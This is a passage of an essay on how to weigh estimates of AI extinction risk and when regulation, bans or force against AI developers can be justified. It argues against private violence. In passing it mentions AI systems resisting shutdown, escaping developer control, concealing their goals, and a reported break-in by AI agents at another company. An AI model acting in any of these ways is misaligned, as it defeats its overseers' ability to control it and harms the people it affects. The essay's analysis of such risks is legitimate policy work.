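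*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that experts in the tournament were probably too pessimistic. The participants who worried most about AI were also more pessimistic about a catastrophe seemingly unrelated to AI, which suggests temperament rather than special knowledge. Superforecasters would discover such a bias because their forecasts would keep failing, but experts on catastrophes can go a whole career without a catastrophe to test their predictions. The experts probably knew of dangers that the superforecasters had never considered, but the two groups exchanged arguments before giving their final estimates.

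Self-selection does not show that the specialists are wrong. Someone who studies the evidence, concludes that the danger is great and changes career because of it will also be counted in surveys as a worried specialist. Seismologists in a city on a fault line may worry about earthquakes more than their neighbours do, but that is no reason for the neighbours to dismiss their concern. Self-selection is a reason to discount the specialists' estimates a little, but nobody knows by how much.

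### Superforecasters

Superforecasters have a better claim to neutrality. Most have no career in AI to protect, and they earned their reputation on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasting extinction also involves guessing how governments would respond to a dangerous system and whether a machine could kill people on remote islands. A software engineer has no special insight into either.

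However, superforecasters earned that reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and they expected much slower progress in AI than there has been. One superforecaster in the tournament recalled that many of the others suspected recent advances were hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before. People who expect AI to stay weak will naturally think it unlikely to kill everyone, so if they were wrong about AI's progress, their estimate of extinction risk loses some of its support.

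### Eight weeks of argument

If the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's best arguments, bringing them together should move their estimates closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

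For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

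Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the gap was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models, would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own, including by resisting attempts to shut them down. Based on the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

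A question can matter a lot to one person and still do little to settle the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant whose estimate starts at 25% and who thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring result. If she gets that result, her estimate drops to 6.2%. If she doesn't, which she thinks is 80% likely, it rises slightly, to 29.7%.

The groups disagreed much more about the long run. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These views rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They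 also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the arguments of optimists and pessimists on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, who disagree mainly about causes and forecasts and much less about morality. In the collaboration, the two groups nearly agreed when they were asked about the next thousand years and about large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction. The concerned group put the chance of AI doing such severe harm at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

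It isn't unusual for projects like this to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

So an official can't dismiss one side as lazy or confused and defer to the other. She could wait until 2030, when most of the short-term questions will have answers, and see which group did better, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much good forecasts about 2030 should make us trust forecasts about 2100. Both groups also thought that one of the most informative signs would be whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if those peers are well informed, but an outsider who defers to a whole group may then be counting a few people's judgement several times.

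The gap may matter less for policy than its size suggests. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity differently from a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential catastrophes, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. However, agreement on spending does not imply agreement on coercive measures such as imprisonment.

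### AI forecasters and the public

AI forecasters now do about as well as superforecasters on short-range questions, but their estimates of extinction risk may just repeat the surveys. The companies that train them also have a large stake in the answer. If the worry is that AI systems might conceal their goals, a low estimate from one should give an official little reassurance, because she would believe it only if she already trusted the system.

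Members of the public have a different kind of claim because they will bear the consequences, whether AI kills them or a ban denies them a treatment that AI would have found. That gives them a right to a say in how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't make them good at estimating the risk, and their estimates depend heavily on how researchers phrase the question. A town can vote on how safe its bridge should be without voting on how much weight the bridge can carry. Similarly, voters could help set the level of risk that would justify a coercive measure and leave forecasters to estimate the actual risk.

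### Combining the estimates

Every candidate has serious weaknesses, so the official might ask several and combine their answers. Suppose she asks five people for the probability that AI causes extinction, and they say 0.1%, 2%, 5%, 25% and 95%. The measure she is considering has a threshold of a billion lives, so it must lower the risk by 12 percentage points. For simplicity, assume it would eliminate the risk, so the combined estimate only has to reach 12%.

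The mean is 25.4%, which is more than enough for the measure to pass, but the median is 5%, which is too low. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, she turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 95% becomes 19 and 25% becomes one third. She then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which is 0.093. Converting that back into a probability gives 8.5%, which is also too low.

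The rules also react differently when somebody gives a more extreme answer:

| Rule | The original five | 95% changes to 99.99% | 0.1% changes to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.4% | 26.4% | 25.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.5% | 24.5% | 2.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Under the mean, the person who says 95% can get the measure through alone, because the mean would be 19% even if the other four all said zero. A sceptic has no such power, because the mean barely changes whether she says one in a thousand or one in a million. Under the geometric mean of odds, estimates near 0% and near 100% both have a large effect, and anyone who says exactly 0% makes the combined figure zero. The median amounts to a majority vote. Only two of the five put the risk above 12%, so the measure fails however high those two estimates are.

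There is a good argument for each. If exactly one of the five is right and you have no idea which, the probability of extinction is the mean of their estimates. If all five are reading the same evidence and making errors of judgement, the geometric mean of odds lets an error that makes the odds ten times too high cancel one that makes them ten times too low. The median is harder to manipulate, which is attractive when people may go to prison because of the result. But it ignores how far the estimates are from the middle, which should matter to someone who multiplies lives by probabilities.

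No rule for combining estimates makes up for a badly chosen panel. The median rises from 5% to 25% if the official invites two more safety leaders who both say 25%, and falls to 2% if she instead invites two more sceptics who say 0.1%. Combining estimates also works best when people reached them separately, and they often haven't. The organisers of the 2022 tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

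### Developers who accept the danger

Developers know more than anyone about the systems they haven't released. They also have reasons to overstate or understate the risk, since a dangerous product sounds powerful to investors but attracts regulators. Their estimates are still useful when the aim is to stop the company that made them, because it then seems to matter less whose estimate is best.

This is part of the thinking behind the November 2026 lawsuit. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by putting public health at risk and disrupting people's use of computers and other property.

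Their lawyers at Platkin LLP open with the defendants' own warnings and comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Besides Amodei's 25%, they quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also quote Elon Musk of SpaceX, who compared AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They add that Anthropic has told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

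As evidence of a probability, these quotations are thinner than they look. Only Amodei gives a number, and his isn't specifically for extinction. Altman's remark is 11 years old. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is there for saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", which someone could say with a P(doom) of almost anything. So the plaintiffs can quote a figure back at Anthropic, but they have none for the other four. (They also cite harm that has already happened, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company in July, so their case doesn't rest entirely on forecasts.)

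If a judge restrained Anthropic because of Amodei's 25% estimate, Amodei couldn't complain that the state was acting on a belief he rejects, which is the complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect. But he could accept the figure and still object to the order. He might say that stopping Anthropic would leave the field to less careful companies, so the risk would stay the same or rise. That argument would be weaker if the suit also named Anthropic's main American rivals, but an injunction in San Francisco wouldn't stop anyone in China. He might also say that a 75% chance of things going well is worth a great deal, and that the court should weigh it.

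Other people don't have to accept that trade just because he does. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. If he is right, they could agree with everyone else about the size of the risk and still disagree about whether it is worth taking. A developer's decision to carry on is therefore no evidence that the danger is acceptable, even though the developer's estimate is evidence about the danger itself.

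If governments routinely held developers to their own figures, they would also punish honesty. A company that admitted to a 25% risk would have to stop, while one that said 0.1% could continue, so they would all soon say 0.1%. Governments can use a developer's own estimate to answer one objection from that company, but for a law that binds the whole industry, they need an estimate that doesn't depend on who was frank in an interview.

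### Justifying coercion to people who reject the estimate

Whoever does the coercing has to settle on an estimate. Elected officials have a reasonable claim to do this, because they can hear from everyone else whose estimate might count and voters can remove them. But they also face the greatest temptation to choose a convenient estimate. An official who wants a new power can look for a forecaster whose estimate would justify it, and she will find one, because published estimates range from 0.0001% to 99.99%. It would help if she had to choose the panel of forecasters and the rule for combining their estimates before hearing any of them, and it would help more if someone else chose both.

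Even if she chooses honestly, many of the people she coerces will reject the figure. Liberal political philosophers, most famously John Rawls, have argued that citizens should exercise power over one another only on grounds that all of them could reasonably accept. An engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% might face prison if she keeps training large models. The state can tell her that other people put the risk at 20%, but from her point of view it would be imprisoning her because of their mistake.

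The obvious reply is that requiring every reasonable person to accept the estimate gives the least worried of them a veto. The lowest reasonable estimate would always be the one that counts, whether everyone else says 2% or 95%. The state can't easily avoid this by calling the least worried people unreasonable, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put in more hours than their opponents and understood their opponents' arguments.

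Like Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, the veto favours the engineer by default. If the people she puts at risk also had a veto, the state could neither ban the research nor allow it. It has to do one or the other, so the principle can't sensibly require everyone to agree on the risk estimate.

The choice of estimate could be left to a procedure that both the sceptics and the worried can accept. For example, a legislature could hear from both groups, publish how it combined their estimates, and pass a law that expires after a few years unless renewed. People who lose elections and court cases often accept results they think are wrong, provided they had a fair hearing and a chance to reverse them. Such acceptance is much harder for someone who goes to prison than for someone who has to file a report.

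Some measures can be justified without agreement on the size of the risk. If we count every existential catastrophe as extinction, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% implies an expected loss of about 10 million lives. A measure that must save at least a million expected lives to be justified would meet that threshold on the sceptics' estimate if it removed a fifth of the risk. The state could then justify it to them without relying on anyone's estimate of 20%, though it would still have to persuade them that the measure works and that possible deaths should count in proportion to their probability.

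### People acting alone

If private individuals may each use force based on their own estimates, there are as many chances to act on a bad estimate as there are individuals, whereas a legislature that relies on a bad estimate makes one mistake. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the case for it.

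Suppose that 20 people could each use force against an AI company, and that the threshold for doing so is not met. Each judges carefully and independently, with only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is met. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them acts. With 100 people, that chance is over 99%. To keep the chance of an attack by any of the 20 to 5%, each would need an error rate of about 0.26%.

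The calculation assumes that their errors are independent. If they have all read the same book and would all make the same mistake, the figure falls towards 5%. But if one of them acts, the 19 who hold back can never undo it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* considers whether people could avoid the curse by taking each other's opinions into account. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. Real people start from different assumptions, as the adversarial collaboration showed, and don't always know what others honestly think. Even so, they can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar correction by offering less than they think the prize is worth, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated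 its value.

Someone who believes that the threshold for violence has been crossed should reason the same way. Suppose you start out undecided, and you and two other people each judge such things correctly 95% of the time. If you conclude that the threshold is met and they both conclude that it isn't, the chance that you are right is only 5%. In reality, a great many people have heard the warnings about AI, and almost none have concluded that they should attack anyone.

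The curse applies to developers as well. If 20 companies could each build a lethal system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one builds it is also 64%. That is a good reason to take the decision away from individual companies, but not to give it to individual attackers, who would also be acting for everyone on one person's judgement.

Dossier's newsletter piece *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, written after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, blames the attack on people who warn about extinction and accuses them of building an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". It argues that consistent utilitarians with even modestly high estimates of the risk can't stop at petitions. It accepts that campaign groups condemned the attack and seemed sincere, but complains that no prominent figure has explained what should happen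 if democracy proves too slow.

Yudkowsky, one of the people it names, has a P(doom) about as high as anyone's but rejects the conclusion. He wants a law backed by force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Altman would have nothing to fear from it as long as he didn't build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky grants that predictable laws can still be terribly unjust. His contrast between lawful and private force fits a well-run state better than a bad one, since some governments use force as unpredictably as any criminal. But that is a reason to insist on the rule of law, and a person who attacks somebody because of a private forecast departs further from it than most governments do.

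He answers the question about democracy by arguing that private violence would still not work, because the failure of lawful methods doesn't make unlawful ones effective. In his view, an attacker who somehow stopped 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, slightly later. He points out that in 1945 many people expected nuclear weapons to spread until somebody used them. They responded by building the agreements that slowed the spread, not by attacking the owners of uranium mines.

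Violence could easily make things worse. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that frightened executives would speed up, and that companies would cite security to justify cancelling outside audits and removing whistleblower protections. Even for someone who puts the risk at 98%, a rise to 99% would mean another 83 million deaths in expectation. A reader replies that violent environmental groups don't seem to have done much harm to mainstream climate activism. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that violence would help.

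If ineffectiveness were the only objection to coercion, someone who thought they had a better plan could still argue for it. The unilateralist's curse gives them a reason to distrust that plan, since a mistaken person would feel just as sure of it. Coercion also raises a question of legitimacy, whether or not the plan works. If a high private estimate of the risk entitled people to use force, so would a low one. Someone convinced that AI is safe and that millions of patients will die if it is delayed could justify attacking the officials who enforce a ban. Neither side's victims could appeal, vote their attackers out or find out in advance how to stay safe.

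*Dossier* is right that utilitarianism sets no fixed limit on what could be justified, although the violence would still have to work. A threshold deontologist requires more, because a high probability of catastrophe doesn't give a private person the authority to punish or disarm anyone. Most legal systems let people use force to protect others from an attack that is happening or about to happen. A forecast that AI will kill everyone at some point in the coming decades doesn't describe such an attack, however high its probability.

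## How much coercion, and what it would achieve

A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until it has convinced a regulator that the aircraft is safe, and nobody may run a nuclear reactor without a licence. Both rules are coercive, but hardly anyone thinks governments must prove that a catastrophe is coming before they enforce them. States routinely restrain people who impose risks on others. If AI developers impose a risk, a government could apparently demand reports, tests and licences from them for the same reason, without first deciding how many lives must be at stake to justify it.

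### What other industries have to prove

In several industries, regulators publish the level of risk they will tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that, under US aviation guidance, failures serious enough to prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For each nuclear plant, UK regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. This goal isn't legally binding, but it has influenced the agency's decisions.

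Britain's Health and Safety Executive also has a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is estimated at more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

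To compare AI with these limits, we have to turn forecasts for 2050 or 2100 into yearly risks. The table spreads the risk in each forecast evenly over the years it covers.

| Event | Source of the figure | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | LEAP experts, 2% by 2050 | 1 in 1,200 |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | Tournament superforecasters, 2.13% by 2100 | 1 in 3,600 |
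| Industrial accident kills 50 or more | HSE limit | 1 in 5,000 |
| A particular member of the public dies | HSE limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI causes extinction | Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 21,000 |

Even the superforecasters think the chance of AI killing over 800 million people in a given year is higher than the chance HSE would allow of a chemical plant killing 50.

The case against AI is weaker under HSE's limit for individuals. If AI killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the LEAP figure would give each person a risk of about 1 in 12,000 a year, just inside the limit. The superforecasters' figure for extinction is inside it too. But both are far above the lower limit of 1 in a million, and risks between the two limits still create duties. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors that an operator in this range must take any reasonable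 precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Pushing the comparison much further would be a mistake. HSE's inspectors sometimes assumed that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be ten times as rare. On that assumption, the limit for an event that kills 830 million people would be 1 in 83 billion a year, and nobody could show that any technology meets it. HSE warns that its limit may not be appropriate even for a dam failure.

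The figures also differ in quality, because engineers can test valves and count how often they fail, while most AI estimates are gut judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this is why governments shouldn't act on them. But in safety regulation, missing evidence usually counts against the operator. A company that applied to build a reactor and said nobody could estimate the risk of a meltdown would not get a licence. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary can still object to treating AI like a reactor, but they would need to explain why even the superforecasters' low figures are too high.

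AI developers don't have to meet a numerical limit of this kind. Risk thresholds like aviation's are rare in the industry, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Many also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. Small risks can then add up, because each release can look nearly harmless compared with a rival's latest model.

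#### Bans without a catastrophe

Regulators have sometimes banned a product outright without expecting any disaster. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises so easily that it was very difficult to keep workers from breathing it in. HSE considers such bans when a risk is so high and so difficult to control that nobody could be confident any reasonable precaution would work. That sounds a lot like Hubinger's description of superintelligence, which he says his company has no plan for aligning.

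Not every ban needs a threshold in the millions. The ban on 2-naphthylamine was easy to justify partly because industry had alternatives and few people lost anything they badly needed. A ban on advanced AI would be harder to justify because it would burden billions of people who endanger nobody.

### Developers and bystanders

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was negligent. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault if the burden of a precaution, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, times the loss it would cause, L:

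**B < P × L**

This is the multiplicative model without a threshold. Hand didn't ask whether the accident would be terrible enough to override the owner's freedom, because nobody has a right to endanger other people's property through carelessness. The same goes for lives. If a developer could remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the precaution would save 8,300 lives in expectation, and skipping it would be reasonable only if it were extremely burdensome.

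Coercing developers is therefore easier to justify than coercing bystanders, at least when developers are being made to take precautions. They choose to create the risk and profit from it, and most of the people who bear it never agreed to it. MIT Sloan quotes the researcher Slattery as saying that the people best placed to reduce AI risks "are not the ones most likely to suffer the consequences", and he suggests that laws and treaties may therefore be necessary.

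Developers' good intentions don't restore the full constraint against coercing them. Some believe that they make the world safer by building powerful AI before somebody more reckless does. But we take a drunk driver's keys even if he sincerely believes that he drives better than the sober stranger who would otherwise take the car.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. He argues that the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence, because the driver chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk. Many philosophers think that's too harsh on someone who did nothing wrong. But justifying an inspection of an AI developer doesn't require so strong a view. If the developer's system turns out to be harmless, the inspection will have wasted some time and money, whereas an unnecessary killing can't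 be undone.

Responsibility also thins out quickly as we move away from the people who decide to train a dangerous system:

- An engineer who improves the training code contributes to the risk, but she could leave and the company would hire someone else.
- A small firm that adapts a weak model for dentists contributes almost nothing to the risk, but a broad law could bind it anyway.
- Customers pay for the next system through their subscriptions. Hardly anyone would call them attackers.
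- Patients waiting for a drug, and workers whose jobs depend on AI, may contribute nothing at all.
- People who live beside a foreign data centre have no say in what happens inside it, and none in the decision to bomb it.

A measure that affects several of these groups has to be justified to each of them. A missile strike might be easy to justify to an executive who ignored a worldwide ban but impossible to justify to a family living nearby. The threshold for severe measures therefore depends mainly on what can be justified to bystanders.

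Some people would let developers carry on and make them pay if something goes wrong. Anthropic suggested this approach in 2024 for SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* discusses its proposal to rely on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. This could work for a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim, judge it or pay it. Any legal restraint on that risk has to apply before the harm occurs.

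### Two tests for acting early

American courts have already tried to decide when a state may act early against a grave but uncertain danger. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. They hadn't attempted a revolution, and no one showed that they were close to one. The leading opinion adopted Judge Learned Hand's test from the appeals court, under which judges should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies restricting speech as far as necessary to avoid the danger.

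This is Learned Hand's rule for barges again, now applied to a freedom that people do have a right to. A court can look at how often barges break loose, but in *Dennis* nobody estimated the probability of a communist revolution. The judges hardly needed to, because the evil was so grave that almost any probability would have been enough. Justice Douglas, dissenting, called the defendants "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" whose wares remained unsold. The government went on to prosecute more than a hundred other party members.

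The Court replaced the test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. The Court threw out his conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating force only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A tiny chance of an enormous evil was no longer enough. (The justices never formally overruled *Dennis*, but courts have used the newer test for such cases ever since.)

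*Dennis* should trouble anyone who would justify coercing AI developers by multiplying lives by probabilities. Extinction is graver than a revolution, and its probability is at least as hard to estimate, so the *Dennis* test could justify almost anything. But the rationale for the imminence test may not carry over to AI. When a speaker calls for violence at some future date, other people have time to answer him, and police can still arrest anyone who starts acting on his words, so waiting does little harm. With a superintelligence, gentler remedies might no longer be available by the time the danger looks imminent.

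Training a large model is also not much like giving a speech. Inspecting a data centre doesn't stop anyone from expressing an opinion, so *Brandenburg* doesn't forbid it. Banning the publication of research comes much closer to restricting what the Court was protecting.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The choice between these tests became a practical question in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

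Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it.

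Fifty deaths is a low threshold, and it is the same number that HSE uses in its limit for industrial accidents. But HSE calls the accident intolerable when its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, whereas Commerce would have to show that the AI disaster was imminent. Huxiu's Chinese-language *Anthropic Reported to Have Given Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill* (2026) argues that no publicly disclosed AI incident so far would have met the test.

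The requirement of imminence is a little surprising given Anthropic's own policy paper. The company said the draft represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). That framework, published in June, defined a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material" (Anthropic, 2026). A 5% chance of disaster in 2040 could be foreseeable and material now without being imminent.

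#### Why a company might want a high bar

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers from workplaces and chemicals, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. He also noted that the bill would leave export controls and national security powers in place.

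There is already an example of the abuse he worries about. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 12 June the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. A court could have asked the government for its reasons. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants the government to have stronger powers than the draft bill offers, but even he thinks the suspension permanently damaged relations with allies.

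But Mowshowitz rejects the analogy with workplaces. He argues that ordinary industrial dangers do limited harm, so a court can balance harms against benefits, while a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also says the workplace law is quicker than Cimino implies, since the Labor Secretary can get a temporary order without notifying the employer.

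The workplace law's definition of imminent danger would also help here. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously harm someone immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. Imminence therefore depends on how long the remedy takes. If inspectors need two months to make an employer repair a wall that is likely to fall next month, the danger is already imminent.

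For AI, the last useful moment to intervene may come well before anyone is about to die. An injunction against a company can't stop copies of its model that are already running on somebody else's computers. If a model is likely to escape when its developer connects it to the internet, the time to block it is before then. If "imminent" refers to this last useful moment, imminence is a much better test than it first appears, but it can be stretched. Someone who thinks an international treaty takes ten years to negotiate could call any danger in the next decade imminent. To prevent that, a court could ask for evidence that each gentler remedy would come too late.

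#### Forecasts as a trigger

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes basing regulation on the probability of disaster instead of its imminence. AI forecasters would get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each forecaster would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters, such as a biological attack within one, three, six or twelve months if the developer deploys its next model. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation.

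This is close to the test in *Dennis*, except that it uses an actual forecast, while the judges relied only on their fears. Short horizons also help, because officials could check a year later whether the events that forecasters called likely had happened more often than the others. They couldn't check whether a ban had prevented a disaster, though. Somebody would also have to choose the trigger, which again raises the question of where to set the threshold. But forecasts like these seem good enough to justify a pause of a few days while a court hears both sides.

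### An enforced international halt

One country's laws can't stop others from building a superintelligence, so some people want a worldwide halt. The most detailed plan is the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit below what leading companies used for their best models in 2023. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also outlaw research that makes superintelligence easier to build, including work on training methods that need fewer chips.

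The coalition could respond to countries that carry on regardless with economic pressure, then sabotage and finally force. Yudkowsky had made the same point more bluntly in *Time* in March 2023, writing that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not signed the agreement, and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium.

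The treaty would be less coercive between its members than it looks, because a country that signs has agreed to the inspections. Non-members haven't agreed to anything, and neither have the scientists in member countries who could go to prison for publishing an algorithm. Those scientists would have a good claim to the protection that *Brandenburg* gives to speech.

#### Necessity, proportionality and last resort

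Philosophers and lawyers traditionally apply three tests to the use of force. Force must be necessary to prevent the harm, its damage must not be out of proportion to the good it does, and peaceful alternatives must be exhausted or hopeless. A high probability of extinction makes proportionality easier to satisfy, but it does little to show that force is necessary or that peaceful alternatives won't work.

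On necessity, bombing one data centre prevents extinction only if its owners can't rebuild it and nobody else builds the same thing. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a discouraging precedent. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack set off a covert weapons programme much more determined than what had come before. Data centres are easier to hide than some nuclear facilities, and the designs for AI models fit on a hard drive. But the most advanced chips come from very few factories, so a coalition that controlled those factories could slow rebuilding.

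Last resort is probably the hardest test for military force to pass at the moment, because nobody has yet seriously tried the peaceful options. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes using trade measures to get China to agree to a slower pace, and it notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all just called for slowing down. Since the companies themselves want a slowdown, a government has several other steps to try before using missiles.

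International law has its own test of imminence. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". No foreseeable data centre would meet that standard when construction begins. Yudkowsky would answer that by the time one did, a missile would be useless. If he's right about the technology, the standard is wrong for AI. But a state should need more than its own forecast to justify relaxing a rule against starting wars.

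#### The one percent doctrine

Governments have relaxed it before. The journalist Ron Suskind reports that in November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind called this the one percent doctrine and argued that it shaped what the government did in the following years, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invaders found no stockpiles of the weapons they had come to remove, and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence.

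Historians disagree about how much Cheney's one percent doctrine had to do with the invasion of Iraq, but its reasoning is much worse than multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Someone who multiplies counts a 1% chance of a million deaths as 10,000 deaths, then subtracts the deaths the response will cause. Someone who follows Cheney's rule counts it as a million, subtracts nothing, and ignores the possibility that the response won't work. All three mistakes are easy to make about AI, because once somebody has pictured everyone dying, the side effects of preventing it seem too small to count.

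### What slower progress might save

The nearest thing to a forecast of the risk with and without a coercive measure comes from the LEAP panel. In its Wave 9 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to consider two futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts then estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity:

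| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a government could turn the rapid future into the slow one, and that speed accounts for the whole difference in risk between them. The risk of catastrophe by 2050 would then fall by four percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill at least 830 million people, a tenth of humanity, the measure would save at least 33 million lives in expectation. That figure would rise to 332 million if a catastrophe were certain to kill everyone.

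#### The cures that would come later
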